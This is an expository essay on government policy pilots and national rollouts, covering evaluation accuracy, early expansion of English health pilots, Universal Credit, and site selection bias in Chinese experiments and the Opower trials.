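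A modest loss of accuracy is enough to reverse the ranking. If the national evaluation were correct only 72 per cent of the time, instead of 80, for both good and bad reforms, the pilot would be about as good as national rollout even if withdrawal were free. If it were correct less than 65 per cent of the time, the government would do best to ignore the results and keep the reform.

Many rollouts probably teach less than that, because nobody plans to evaluate them properly. Vojtkova, Smith and Vadgama (2025), in a playbook for the innovation agency Nesta and the consultancy BIT, report that in 2019 the British government had robust evaluation plans for only £35 billion of its £432 billion of spending on major projects. They blame the failure of the Green Deal, a loan scheme for home energy improvements, on flawed assumptions that went untested for three years and cost taxpayers £240 million.

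Scotland's smoke-free law was much better evaluated than most rapid rollouts. The law banned smoking in all enclosed public places at the end of March 2006, with no trial areas. England, which had no such ban at the time, could serve as a comparison. Pell, Haw and colleagues had also started collecting data before the ban for their study, *Smoke-free Legislation and Hospitalizations for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2008). They recorded admissions for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina, at nine hospitals that handled 64 per cent of Scottish cases. Admissions fell from 3,235 in the ten months before the law to 2,684 in the same months a year later.

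That is a fall of 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in England over the same period. Scottish admissions had fallen by an average of 3 per cent a year during the previous decade, and never by more than 9 per cent in any year. Blood tests also supported the explanation that people were breathing less smoke. Among patients who had never smoked, the average level of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, fell from 0.68 to 0.56 nanograms per millilitre. Admissions in this group fell by 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent among smokers.

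The published margin of error, 16 to 18 per cent, understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. If we treat each period's admissions as a count that varies by chance, the range is about 13 to 21 per cent, and even that leaves out other changes from year to year. The comparison also covers only two countries, so anything else that affected Scotland alone could account for part of the gap. *Health fears go up in smoke* (2008), an article in the opinion magazine Spiked, objected that national admissions had returned to their old level, with 16,199 in the year before the law and 16,212 in its second year. Its figures imply a national fall of only about 7 per cent in the first year. National records and a study of nine hospitals may count cases differently, and neither total shows how many cases there would have been without the law. England could not serve as a comparison for the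 second year because it introduced its own ban in July 2007.

There is good evidence that the law reduced exposure to smoke, and the law probably prevented some heart attacks, though the size of that effect is less certain than the 17 per cent estimate implies. The law was also a good candidate for rapid introduction, because the Scottish Parliament could have repealed it without dismantling a public service, and a two-year pilot would have left people outside the pilot area breathing smoke at work.

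### The case for speed

Some reforms work only as a package. A scheme to move patients out of hospital sooner needs both earlier discharge and more care at home, so a pilot of earlier discharge alone could fail even if the full scheme would succeed. In the worked example, waiting is worthwhile only if a good reform would pass the pilot at least about 69 per cent of the time. The rate could easily be lower for a pilot that leaves out an essential part of the package.

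A government can also lose its chance to legislate while it waits for a pilot's result. If the probability of this happening during the two-year pilot is more than about 16 per cent, the irrevocable rollout has the higher expected value. That is not a high threshold for a country with elections every four or five years. The Earnings Top-Up trial, for example, outlasted the government that began it.

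Economists debated these points when communism fell in Eastern Europe. Roland (2003), in *Transition*, writes that the dominant early advice was to free prices, sell state firms and pass new laws all at once, while the public was still willing to accept upheaval, and to make the changes hard to reverse. On this view, a partial reform creates groups who profit from the half-finished system and block the rest. Roland, who favours gradual reform, argues that this is inconsistent, because if the parts of a reform depend on each other, a half-finished reform is unstable and the country must go forward or back rather than stay stuck halfway.

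Another argument for speed concerns voters. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* that voters may reject a reform that they would later vote to keep, even if everyone is rational and knows the reform's total effect. In a version of their example, 40 of 100 voters work in an industry that the reform will help and 60 in one that it will hurt. Twenty of those 60 will move to the growing industry and gain. If each winner gains £200 and each loser loses £200, then 60 people gain, 40 lose and the country is £4,000 better off. But nobody in the shrinking industry knows in advance who will move. Each worker there has a one-in-three chance of gaining £200 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, an average loss of about £67, so all 60 vote against the reform.

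Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that most of them later regret. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake is easier to correct than rejecting a good reform. Once a bad reform is in place, people discover how it affects them and can repeal it, but if they reject a good one, they learn nothing and have no reason to reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which businesses opposed at first and later defended strongly.

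An ordinary pilot may do little to solve this problem. Voters in the example already know the total effect, and a worker could not learn from another district's results whether she will be among those who move. She could find out under a national reform that voters could reverse. This is a good reason to introduce some reforms quickly, but it depends on their being easy to reverse, and the advisers in Eastern Europe wanted reforms to be hard to undo.

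Later public support is also weak evidence that a reform was worth imposing. Authoritarian governments carried out the four trade reforms, so voters had no chance to reject them beforehand. In a comment on the paper, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone adds that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, they will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand with full knowledge of its effects.

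### Between a small pilot and a full rollout

A government can also introduce a package of reforms one part at a time. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this choice for economies like those of Eastern Europe, where no one knew the total effect of reform or its effect on each person. They found that a gradual package may be easier to start. People who would reject an irreversible package introduced all at once may accept the first part if they can still reverse it when it goes badly, before they go through the rest.

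Roland, summarizing this work, advises governments to start with the parts of a reform most likely to please voters. If the parts depend on each other, people who like the early results will accept a less popular step to avoid losing what they have gained. This order helps keep a reform alive, but it can be a poor way to find out whether the reform works, since an evaluator would usually want to test the most doubtful part first. Dewatripont and Roland also note, in an earlier version of their paper, that gradual reform can encourage enough private investment to make later reversal harder.

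The economist Charles Manski proposes dividing people instead of dividing the reform. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, suggests giving a new policy to a randomly chosen share of the whole population, often a large share, and adjusting it as results arrive. To set the share, he uses *regret*, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. In the worked example, introducing the reform everywhere risks a regret of £800 million if it is bad, and introducing it nowhere risks £1,000 million if it is good. Manski's rule makes the worst possible regret as small as it can be:

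share receiving the reform = (best case − status quo) ÷ (best case − worst case)

With a best case of £100 million a year, a worst case of −£80 million and a status quo of zero, the share is 100 ÷ 180, or about 56 per cent. The worst possible regret falls to £444 million.

People can apply the rule even when they disagree about how likely the reform is to succeed, but they may then argue about the worst case instead. If opponents insist that the reform could lose £400 million a year, the share falls to 20 per cent. The protection would also reduce the expected value from £280 million under full rollout to £156 million if the government kept the 56 per cent split for all ten years.

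The proposal becomes more attractive when the share of people given the new policy can change as results arrive. Manski illustrates this with a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Pupils without it complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades, while the average for pupils with it could at first be anywhere from zero to four. The rule gives the programme to 32.5 per cent of pupils. A year later, 90 per cent of the first group have completed their first grade, so their average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40 per cent. Later results are also good, and the share rises to 50, then 70, then 100 per cent. Unlike most trials, this arrangement draws participants from everyone the policy would cover and follows the outcome that matters. It also allows more people to have the new policy without requiring it to pass a significance test first.

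In the reform example, giving the reform to a large random share of areas can be better than either a small pilot or full rollout. Suppose the government gives it to 56 per cent of areas for two years, then extends or withdraws it according to the result. Withdrawing it from those areas would cost £40 million, compared with £150 million for the whole country, where the old service would have closed by then. The partial rollout is worth £346 million, the small pilot £333 million, and full rollout with withdrawal £323 million. The partial rollout provides over half of the early gain and keeps a comparison group.

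Not every reform can be divided in this way. *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a forum post that rates ten British Acts of 2026, judges three well suited to random trial areas and five usable only with extra complexity or an imperfect test. It rates one as unworkable for such a trial and one, which funds a memorial, as irrelevant. These are one person's quick ratings, but they identify practical obstacles. For example, buyers could avoid a local ban on tobacco sales by travelling to the next area. Manski accepts that spillovers can rule out his proposal, and that a society may insist on treating similar people alike. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) also makes an exception for large fixed costs, because running two systems side by side can be too expensive. Even where none of these obstacles applies, the calculation assumes that ministers will wait two years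 and then act on the result.

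## Why do pilots turn into rollouts before they report?

Some governments announce that a reform will go national while evaluators are still collecting data from the pilot. In other cases nobody makes a clear decision, but offices, computer systems and claimants adapt to the reform until it is too hard to withdraw. Either way, the pilot has become a *de facto rollout*, and its results come too late to stop the reform.

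Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, reconstructed the history of three programmes that the English Department of Health began in the mid-2000s. They drew on 31 interviews with officials, evaluators and local managers, and on more than 50 policy documents. The pilots were unusually careful, since independent academics evaluated all three programmes and two of the evaluations included randomised trials. In both programmes with randomised trials, the government still announced national expansion before the evaluators had finished.

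### A minister's promise

One of the two was the Individual Budgets trial, in which 13 councils gave a randomly chosen group of social care users a budget to buy their own care. Preparation took longer than officials expected. Councils had no established way to convert a person's needs into a sum of money, and they were largely unable to combine several public funds into one budget.

Less than a year into the programme, Ivan Lewis became care services minister. He soon came to believe in individual budgets, and in October 2006 he announced at a social services conference that they would become national policy. One evaluator, who had thought the minister would wait for the results, described being "fairly gobsmacked" to Ettelt and colleagues.

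After the announcement, councils had to prepare to offer budgets routinely while explaining to people in the control group why they could not have one yet. Everyone in the trial was to have access to a budget after six months, so researchers had only that long to compare people with and without one. That was little time for someone to agree a budget, plan their care and find people to provide it. Some people in the control group may also have put off changes to their care because they knew a budget was coming. Ettelt and colleagues write that the decision "hugely undermined" the credibility of the experiment, though they offer no evidence that it changed the control group's outcomes.

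The evaluators found that budgets were less cost-effective and harder to introduce than officials had expected. By one evaluator's account, some people at the first presentation refused to believe the draft findings. The department later published a 40-page brochure that, in the evaluators' view, glossed over the problems. The findings could still help councils run the scheme, but Lewis had already decided to roll it out nationally.

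In 1969 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that politicians stake their reputations on a policy before they test it, and then find an unfavourable result hard to accept. Ettelt and colleagues think the English programmes support his argument. British institutions may make the problem worse. Jowell notes that many British policies start as manifesto commitments, and that by the time a bill becomes law it may contain compromises too complex to reopen. In the United States, one state can test a policy that nobody has promised to introduce nationally.

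### Timetables shorter than the trial

Even a minister with an open mind may be unable to wait for a pilot's results. Officials told Jowell's panel that whether to run a pilot depended largely on practical matters, above all the time available. The government expanded the New Deal for Lone Parents before evaluators could measure its main effect. The pilot began in mid-1997, and evaluators estimated that after 18 months the number of lone parents on Income Support, the benefit most of them lived on, was 3.3 per cent lower than it would have been without the scheme. They could not have measured this until about the start of 1999, some nine months after advisers began offering the scheme throughout Britain.

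Some reforms, such as a change to the school curriculum or a campaign against heart disease, may need years or even decades to produce a measurable benefit. Jowell accepts that in such cases governments tend to act without waiting for the results. He recommends that evaluators plan for interim findings and publish them with warnings about their limits. These findings give ministers some evidence to work with, but also an opportunity to expand the reform before the full results arrive.

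### Pressure from places without the reform

Pilots of the Education Maintenance Allowance, which paid teenagers to stay in education, later spread to another 41 areas. The pressure from MPs in neighbouring constituencies is easy to understand, because a family just outside a pilot area could work out exactly how much money it was missing out on.

Jowell describes the pressure as eventually "intense" but does not say that it caused the extension, and the government had more or less settled the broad policy before the pilot began. Such demands can weaken an evaluation as well as pre-empt it, because each new area that joins can no longer serve as a control. This evaluation did have 11 control areas, and experience from the pilots influenced the national scheme. For example, the government planned to have a single national body process applications, which would reduce paperwork for schools.

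The Home Office ran three pilots of Drug Treatment and Testing Orders in England and Wales, judged them a success and introduced the orders nationally. The Scottish Executive, as the devolved government was then known, ran its own pilots in Glasgow and Fife to see how the orders would work under Scottish conditions. It began a phased rollout across Scotland in September 2001, before the final evaluation appeared in 2002. Jowell attributes the early start partly to the rollout in England and Wales and partly to political pressure in the Scottish Parliament.

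### Encouraging early results

The Scottish Executive also had interim findings that it considered good enough to go ahead. The final evaluation was favourable too, but some judges still had little experience of the orders at the time. Orders could last up to three years, so early results provide little evidence about what happens after the longest ones end.

A government that acts on interim findings is more likely to expand a reform because of a lucky result. Suppose a reform has no effect, and evaluators test for one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they test halfway through the trial and again at the end, the risk of finding an effect at least once rises to about 8 per cent. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14 per cent. Half of these false findings would suggest harm and so would be unlikely to lead to a rollout.

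Medical researchers also stop some trials early when a drug clearly works, so that the control group can have it. They normally require stronger evidence at the interim stage, which keeps the overall risk of a false result at 5 per cent. A minister keen to expand a reform has no such rule, and may ask for more data only if the early results are bad.

### Pilots meant as demonstrations

The other randomised trial in the study, the Whole System Demonstrators, tested two kinds of equipment in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. With *telehealth*, patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease took readings such as blood pressure at home and sent them electronically to staff, who watched for signs of trouble. With *telecare*, sensors in the home raised an alarm if a frail person might be in danger. The telehealth part recruited 3,230 patients between May 2008 and December 2009.

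Officials chose the name deliberately. One told Ettelt and colleagues that the department did not want a "pilot", because a pilot ends and it wanted a lasting change in how the health service cared for people. Local managers had applied for the chance to show other areas how to use the equipment, and two of the three areas already had experience with it. But the managers ended up in a trial that excluded anyone who had used it before. Meanwhile, the department was paying for a network to encourage other local health organisations to consider investing in the technology.

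A randomised trial makes most sense when researchers are in *equipoise*, meaning that they do not know whether the new treatment is better than the old one. But an important reason for this trial was that officials hoped a large randomised study would win over the many clinicians who doubted the technology, which it could do only if the results were good.

The Department of Health's *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011), a short summary of the first results published that December, reported that telehealth could cut deaths by 45 per cent and emergency admissions by 20 per cent. The department also announced a campaign with industry called "Three Million Lives", after the number of people it thought could benefit from telehealth or telecare, but said that this was not a national target. David Cameron, the prime minister, was less cautious. In a speech reported in The Independent's *Cameron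 plans early access to new drugs for patients*, he called the trial "a huge success" and said that the government was now on a drive to introduce telehealth nationwide.

The government still had no final findings on telecare, which the campaign also covered, and the researchers had not yet published an estimate of whether telehealth was worth its full cost.

The fall in deaths looks smaller in absolute terms. The health secretary said in a speech (*14 November 2012, Jeremy Hunt, Age UK*, 2012) that around 60 people were alive who would otherwise have died. If about half of the 3,230 patients had telehealth, his figures imply that roughly 8 per cent of the comparison group died that year, compared with 4 or 5 per cent of the telehealth group. That would still be a large benefit. Steventon and Bardsley found in *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality* that the difference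 was unlikely to be due to chance, but they warned against too much optimism. Hospital care cost £188 less for each telehealth patient, but this saving was not statistically significant and did not include the cost of telehealth itself.

In March 2013, Henderson, Knapp and colleagues published the missing cost estimate in *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*. They measured the benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Over 12 months, telehealth patients gained 0.012 more QALYs than patients with usual care, or about four days in full health. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that telehealth cost an extra £92,000 for each QALY gained. The health service's advisers normally treated about £30,000 per QALY as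 the upper limit, and by that standard telehealth had an 11 per cent chance of being cost-effective.

This estimate has weaknesses too. It covers only 965 patients and one year, so if telehealth did prevent deaths, it leaves out the survivors' later years of life. Henderson and colleagues also calculated that the cost could fall to £12,000 per QALY if equipment prices dropped by 80 per cent and the monitoring services ran at full capacity. A supporter could defend the rollout as a bet on these lower future costs, arguing that only a national scheme would achieve both conditions. Ministers, however, had presented the technology as already proven.

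The telecare results had appeared the month before. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reports that 46.8 per cent of people with telecare went into hospital within a year, compared with 49.2 per cent of those without it. The gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. It became statistically significant after one method of adjusting for differences between the groups, but not after another.

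### What became of the three million

In his November 2012 speech, Hunt promised that a further 100,000 people would benefit from telehealth during 2013, starting in seven "pathfinder" areas. *Pathfinders losing their way* (2013), an article on the health technology news site Digital Health, reported about 5,000 telehealth users in England in February 2013. Only one of the seven areas could give the site's reporters any figures on planned enrolment or cost.

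That autumn, Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* (2013) reported that Worcestershire had given up trying to buy a telehealth service because no supplier would share the risk. Another area lost its funding after new local health commissioners did not see the scheme as value for money. The technology companies had an interest in keeping the campaign going. According to Digital Health's *3millionlives industry group axed* (2013), the campaign's industry group had 19 contributors and four trade associations, all of which had committed money. NHS England, which had taken over the programme that April, closed the group anyway.

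NHS England scrapped the pathfinder programme itself by the end of November. In *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery* (2013), an NHS England spokeswoman told Digital Health that the 100,000 had been "an ambition rather than a target". In 2014 the campaign continued as Technology Enabled Care Services, with the more modest aim of helping local organisations that wanted to buy such services. In NHS England's *Sir Bruce calls for support for technology enabled care services programme* (2014), its medical director said the old campaign had gone "some way towards making a clear case" for the technology.

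It is hard to tell whether the trial helped stop the rollout. The commissioners who withdrew funding may have known about the cost estimate, but NHS England blamed a lack of support for the pathfinders and the loss of key staff in a reorganisation of the health service. Ministers had announced a national rollout before the evidence was complete. But few patients had received the equipment and no older service had closed to make way for it, so the plan was fairly easy to abandon, apart from some embarrassment.

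### When going back costs too much

Universal Credit became much harder to reverse. Parliament had already passed the law when the Department for Work and Pensions opened a pathfinder pilot in north-west England in April 2013. The pilot had about 1,000 early claims, and at first the department accepted only simple ones, such as those from single people without children. These could help officials find faults in the computer system, but they provided little evidence about how families would cope or whether the new benefit would raise employment.

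Stopping Universal Credit after 1,000 claims would have been manageable, but by 2018 the department had reorganised jobcentres, built new systems and moved hundreds of thousands of people onto the benefit. That year the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, concluded that there was no practical alternative to continuing. It also doubted that the department would ever be able to measure whether Universal Credit had increased employment, one of the main reasons for introducing it.

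The cost of restoring the old arrangements is a good reason to continue a reform, but money already spent is not in itself, because cancelling the reform will not bring it back. In the earlier worked example, a government did better to keep a probably harmful reform once withdrawing it cost more than £247 million. The auditors' conclusion is weak evidence that Universal Credit was a good idea, because a government could reach the same position with a reform it would never have chosen if it had fully known the effects.

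A staged rollout lets officials stop between stages, which in principle avoids this trap. But each stage adds staff, contracts and claimants, so stopping gets harder as the evidence improves. An early decision point is more useful than a late one, even though officials will know less when they reach it.

### Four purposes under one name

The four purposes that Ettelt and colleagues identified each call for a different kind of pilot.

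| Purpose | Starting assumption | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Nobody knows whether the policy is better than what exists | A sound comparison, ideally a randomised trial |
| Early implementation | The policy will go national | Enough sites to make a sizeable start |
| Demonstration | The policy works, and other areas need to see how | The most capable or promising sites |
| Learning | The policy is unfinished | Time to find and fix practical problems |

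If a pilot is not meant as an experiment, expanding it before the final report may be the plan. But all three programmes had several purposes at once. Evaluators saw the telehealth trial as an experiment, while its local managers saw it as a demonstration. Individual Budgets began as an experiment and became early implementation when Lewis made his announcement.

The third programme, the Partnerships for Older People Projects, moved in the opposite direction. Local partnerships set up more than 600 varied projects to keep older people well and out of hospital, and the department at first wanted to learn which kinds worked best where. By the time it asked for a measure of the overall effect, it was too late to choose control groups, so the evaluators had to build a comparison from a national household survey. Officials may have wanted figures to impress the Treasury, though Ettelt and colleagues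 could not establish why the department changed its request.

Leaving a pilot's purpose vague can help recruit local managers. A manager who wants money and recognition for a new service may refuse to join something called an experiment, particularly if it could fail. But a vague purpose also makes early expansion easier, because officials can always say the pilot was meant to prepare for it.

Researchers recalled that Treasury analysts had asked for rigorous evidence of effects and costs, preferably from randomised trials, when the department was planning the evaluations of Individual Budgets and telehealth. But Ettelt and colleagues found little sign that the Treasury followed up when the findings emerged. Asking for evidence creates a stage gate only if someone also withholds the money for expansion until the evidence arrives.

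### In defence of early expansion

A government elected on a promise has a good claim to carry it out, and a pilot can help it do that well. In the Individual Budgets pilot, much of the uncertainty was practical, such as how councils should set a budget and support people who were anxious about managing one. Ettelt and colleagues argue that officials should have checked whether the scheme was workable before testing its effects. On this view, the randomised trial came too early, and a process pilot would have suited the department better.

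This is a sound defence of process pilots, but not of an early rollout whose sponsors have promised results that a trial could check. Continuing a randomised trial after the decision to roll out also raises an ethical problem. People in the control group go without something the government has decided to give everyone, so that the public can learn whether it works. This is harder to defend if the findings cannot change the decision, though they may still help a later government or another country.

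Not every pilot expands early. Earnings Top-Up, the supplement for low-paid workers, ran for its full term and ended after a change of government. Low take-up may also have made it easier to stop. Many eligible workers did not claim, partly because the publicity stopped after six months and partly because they were too isolated to hear about it from one another. That isolation may also have made it hard for them to campaign to keep it, although Jowell does not make that connection. By contrast, parents and MPs asked for more of the education allowance.

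The example is only partly reassuring. A British government let the pilot finish and then dropped the policy, but one that favoured the supplement could have used the same results to argue for a better-publicised national scheme.

### How often does it happen?

The evidence for these mechanisms comes from case studies and reviews, which can show how early expansion happens but not how often. Ettelt and colleagues chose their three programmes in negotiation with department officials, partly to make sure people would talk to them. They picked prominent programmes, which probably attract more promises from ministers than obscure ones. All three came from one department when the government had money for ambitious schemes.

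Jowell's complaint that governments too often rolled policies out early rests on impression rather than a count. His seven case studies allow a rough tally. Two, the New Deal for Lone Parents and the Scottish drug orders, clearly expanded before their evaluators had finished. Earnings Top-Up never expanded, and the Employment Retention and Advancement scheme had not yet started. The seller's information pack had good results but was waiting for Parliament to find time for the legislation. Jowell does not give enough dates to tell whether the education allowance and the stop-smoking services expanded early.

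Two out of seven can't be used to estimate how often governments expand pilots before the evaluators report, because Jowell selected the schemes to illustrate a range of approaches. A reliable estimate would require a full list of pilots, with the dates when the government decided to expand each one and when its evaluators reported. In 2003 Jowell recommended a central electronic library of pilot reports, which would at least have made the reporting dates easy to find.

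## Do a pilot's results hold when the reform is scaled up?

Even if a government waits for its pilot to finish and gets a good result, the reform may have a much smaller effect when the government expands it nationwide. This can happen even when the evaluators made no mistakes, because they measured the reform's effect in the pilot areas, as the pilot's own staff delivered it, while the rest of the country carried on as before.

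A reform that succeeded in a pilot may work less well at scale, for several reasons. The pilot areas may have been places where the reform works unusually well. Local managers who knew that ministers were watching may have put in money and effort that nobody will repeat. A charity or a specialist team may have run the pilot, while ordinary government offices run the national scheme. And once everyone gets the reform, it can change wages, prices or the supply of staff in ways that a small trial could not. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, a 2024 paper on choosing trial sites, calls this loss of effect a "voltage drop", but also allows for a gain, since some reforms may work better once they are widespread.

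### Pilots in favourable places

Much of the evidence on this comes from China, where central ministries often test a policy at selected "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions ran between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment had 19 sites and lasted a little over two years.

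The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, tells ministries to choose fairly representative sites. Wang and Yang checked whether ministries did so by comparing GDP per head in chosen and unchosen places just before each trial. For trials in cities or counties, they compared only places in the same province. The chosen places were richer on average in 80.7 per cent of the trials, and the difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in about half of all the trials.

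Wang and Yang estimate that political incentives account for nearly half of this bias. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more trials, and those who took part in successful ones were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted. When a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked received about 29 per cent more of that ministry's experiments. Places with recent protests received fewer experiments. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer.

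It may also make sense to choose capable places because they can work out how to run a policy and then show others. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) makes this argument about a crop insurance trial that began in 2017. The central government asked provinces for counties that were representative but also had well-established insurance and enough medium-sized farms. The chosen counties produced on average two and a half times as much grain as the others. They were probably good places to learn how to sell and administer the insurance, but a poor guide to how much it would help an average county.

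Wang and Yang doubt that capability explains the general pattern. They argue that if it did, the bias should be greatest in complex experiments, which several ministries run together, and they write that it was slightly greater in simple ones. But their own table shows slightly more bias in the complex experiments, so this argument is weak.

The choice of pilot sites can determine whether a reform appears to work. One Chinese experiment let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the prefectures between them, and more than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties grow but harmed poorer ones, and that its net effect across the whole country would have been about zero. Because the early participants were much richer than average, an evaluation based on the first two years would have shown mostly the benefits. The trial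 later reached poorer counties, and the government ended it in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

A policy's effect on a county's growth is hard to estimate, so randomised trials give a cleaner test of site bias. Opower, an American company, mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save energy. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households at 58 electric utilities. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26 per cent at the 101 later sites.

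Allcott tested whether detailed data on the early households could have predicted the lower figure. He adjusted the early results for differences in house size, electric heating and other characteristics that affected how much people saved. One method's prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high and the other's was 0.66 points too high, a larger error than using the early result unadjusted. For a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

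The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities often started with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Wealthier areas with more environmentally minded residents adopted the programme sooner and responded to it more. Many investor-owned utilities joined only after others had shown that the reports worked, and their customers responded less. But the utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

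The utilities acted reasonably, since a company that can mail only so many reports should send them where they save the most. But multiplying the early saving by the number of households in the country overstates the national saving. Even the average of all 111 trials was too optimistic. Applied to every large American utility, it implied savings of $1.80 billion in the first year, compared with $1.45 billion after Allcott adjusted for differences between utilities.

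Other trials show less bias. Wang and Yang cite research that found little tendency for richer American states to lead in adopting new policies. They also cite a study of cash transfer and microcredit experiments, run by J-PAL and a similar organisation, which found limited site bias, even though the lenders in microcredit trials are unusual. Allcott found that lenders that had worked with researchers on trials differed from others in a database of 1,903 on six of eight characteristics, including size and average loan. Such differences bias a forecast only if they also change the effect being measured.

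### Extra effort during the trial

Local governments can also make a pilot look better by spending more on it. Wang and Yang matched each Chinese pilot to one of six categories of county spending, such as infrastructure or agriculture. They found that spending in that category rose by about 5 per cent when the pilot began, after allowing for the county's overall budget that year, its usual priorities and national trends in each category. The increase was larger where local leaders had better promotion prospects. When policies later went national, spending did not rise significantly in counties that had not taken part in the pilot.

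The difference between spending in trials and at national rollout is less clear than it seems. As a share of the county's budget, spending in the relevant category rose by about 0.2 percentage points during a trial and 0.1 points at national rollout, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could also be 0.2. Some extra spending is also legitimate, because the first places to try a policy have to pay to set it up. But set-up costs don't explain why ambitious leaders spent more than others.

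Ambitious leaders also wrote local plans that differed more from those of earlier participants, perhaps to get noticed. This can produce useful variety, but it makes the results harder to apply elsewhere, since the version that succeeded may not be the one adopted nationally. Local adaptation has also become less common. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, studied 3.7 million Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Industrial policies imposed from above suited local industry and investment 18 to 22 per cent less well. For example, central orders led to unprofitable wind farms in some provinces with little wind.

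### Did the central government correct for luck and effort?

Biased pilots would do less harm if the people reading the results allowed for the bias. Wang and Yang tested whether people do this by looking for events that could improve a trial's results without improving the policy.

The first kind of event was a windfall from land. Chinese counties earn money by releasing farmland for development. How much they earn depends partly on how much of their land is flat enough to build on and partly on national interest rates, which affect demand. Counties control neither factor, and neither is related to the merits of a policy such as a school reform. Wang and Yang used both factors to predict each trial county's land revenue, then tested whether the predicted revenue affected the policy's chances of going national. This method, called *instrumental variables*, excludes any revenue that the county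 raised through its own efforts to make the trial succeed.

They report that when a county's land revenue doubled because of such a windfall, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. If they used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, the increase would be about 2 points. Either way, the central government seems to have credited the policy with some of the effects of the windfall.

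For the other test, Wang and Yang looked at trials during which the local leader changed. They estimated each leader's promotion prospects from age, rank and time in post. When the new leader's prospects were one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between leaders) better than the old one's, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect, so places with frequent turnover probably did not just happen to test better policies.

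These results fit the idea that officials in Beijing mistook luck and effort for good policy, but nobody observed the officials weighing the evidence. The land result may also be less certain than it looks. It rests on 18,464 observations of counties in particular years, but every county in an experiment shares the same outcome, because the policy either goes national or does not, and only 494 experiments on national policies had finished. Wang and Yang's margin of error accounts for similarities between counties in the same province, but apparently not for this shared outcome.

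Despite these biases, expansion was not automatic: about 54 per cent of the finished experiments became national policy, and the central government dropped the rest. For almost a third of the experiments, it had published a timetable for national rollout before the trial began, so by the previous section's standards they look like early implementation. Yet more than a third of the policies with timetables had not gone national by the end of the study.

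The policies that did go national had much smaller effects outside the trial sites. Wang and Yang estimate that the average effect on local economic growth fell by 74 per cent. Places that resembled the trial sites in wealth and public finances gained more from the rollout than places that did not, which is consistent with site bias being part of the reason. The estimate covers very different policies whose effects on growth are hard to isolate, so it is not a general measure of how much the effects of pilots elsewhere would shrink.

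Wang and Yang's (2025) published version in the *Journal of Political Economy* reaches the same main conclusions. Neither version addresses whether China would have done better without the experiments. Running biased trials that stop half of the policies tested might still be better than adopting all of them.

### When a different organisation delivers the reform

An operation on the carotid artery in the neck shows what can go wrong when less experienced staff take over. Two large trials tested it in the 1990s, admitting only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott describes a later study in which Wennberg and colleagues found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients at those hospitals. The trials gave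 a sound estimate of what good surgeons could achieve, but many later patients went to other surgeons.

A trial can test directly whether it matters who runs a reform. In Kenya, Bold and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools to receive an extra teacher on a short-term contract through an international charity, to receive one through the government, or to receive none. Test scores rose in the schools where the charity ran the scheme, but the researchers could not detect any gain where the government ran it. They linked the failure partly to delays and political opposition. If they had tested only the charity's version, their result would have been valid for that version but misleading as a forecast for the national scheme.

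A new provider may do as well as the pilot team, or better. A national health service, for example, may have better records and more purchasing power than the small team that ran its pilot. But the pilot cannot show how well the service would do unless the service takes part.

### Shortages and price changes

A small trial leaves the wider market almost unchanged. One school can hire two good teachers and leave plenty for the others, but if every school tries to hire two in the same summer, some will have to take people they would normally have turned down.

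In the late 1980s Tennessee ran a randomised trial, known as STAR, in which young children in small classes did better on tests than those in ordinary ones. In 1996 California began paying schools across the state to reduce class sizes in the early years, without piloting the change or phasing it in gradually. Schools needed thousands of extra teachers at once and hired many without experience or full certification. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes did raise achievement in California, but that the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many poor pupils.

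Tennessee's trial correctly measured the effect of smaller classes with teachers of roughly the usual quality, but California could not provide both everywhere straight away. A slower rollout would have given colleges time to train more teachers, though some children would have spent longer in large classes. The time needed to train staff is a reason to phase in a reform even when everyone agrees that it works.

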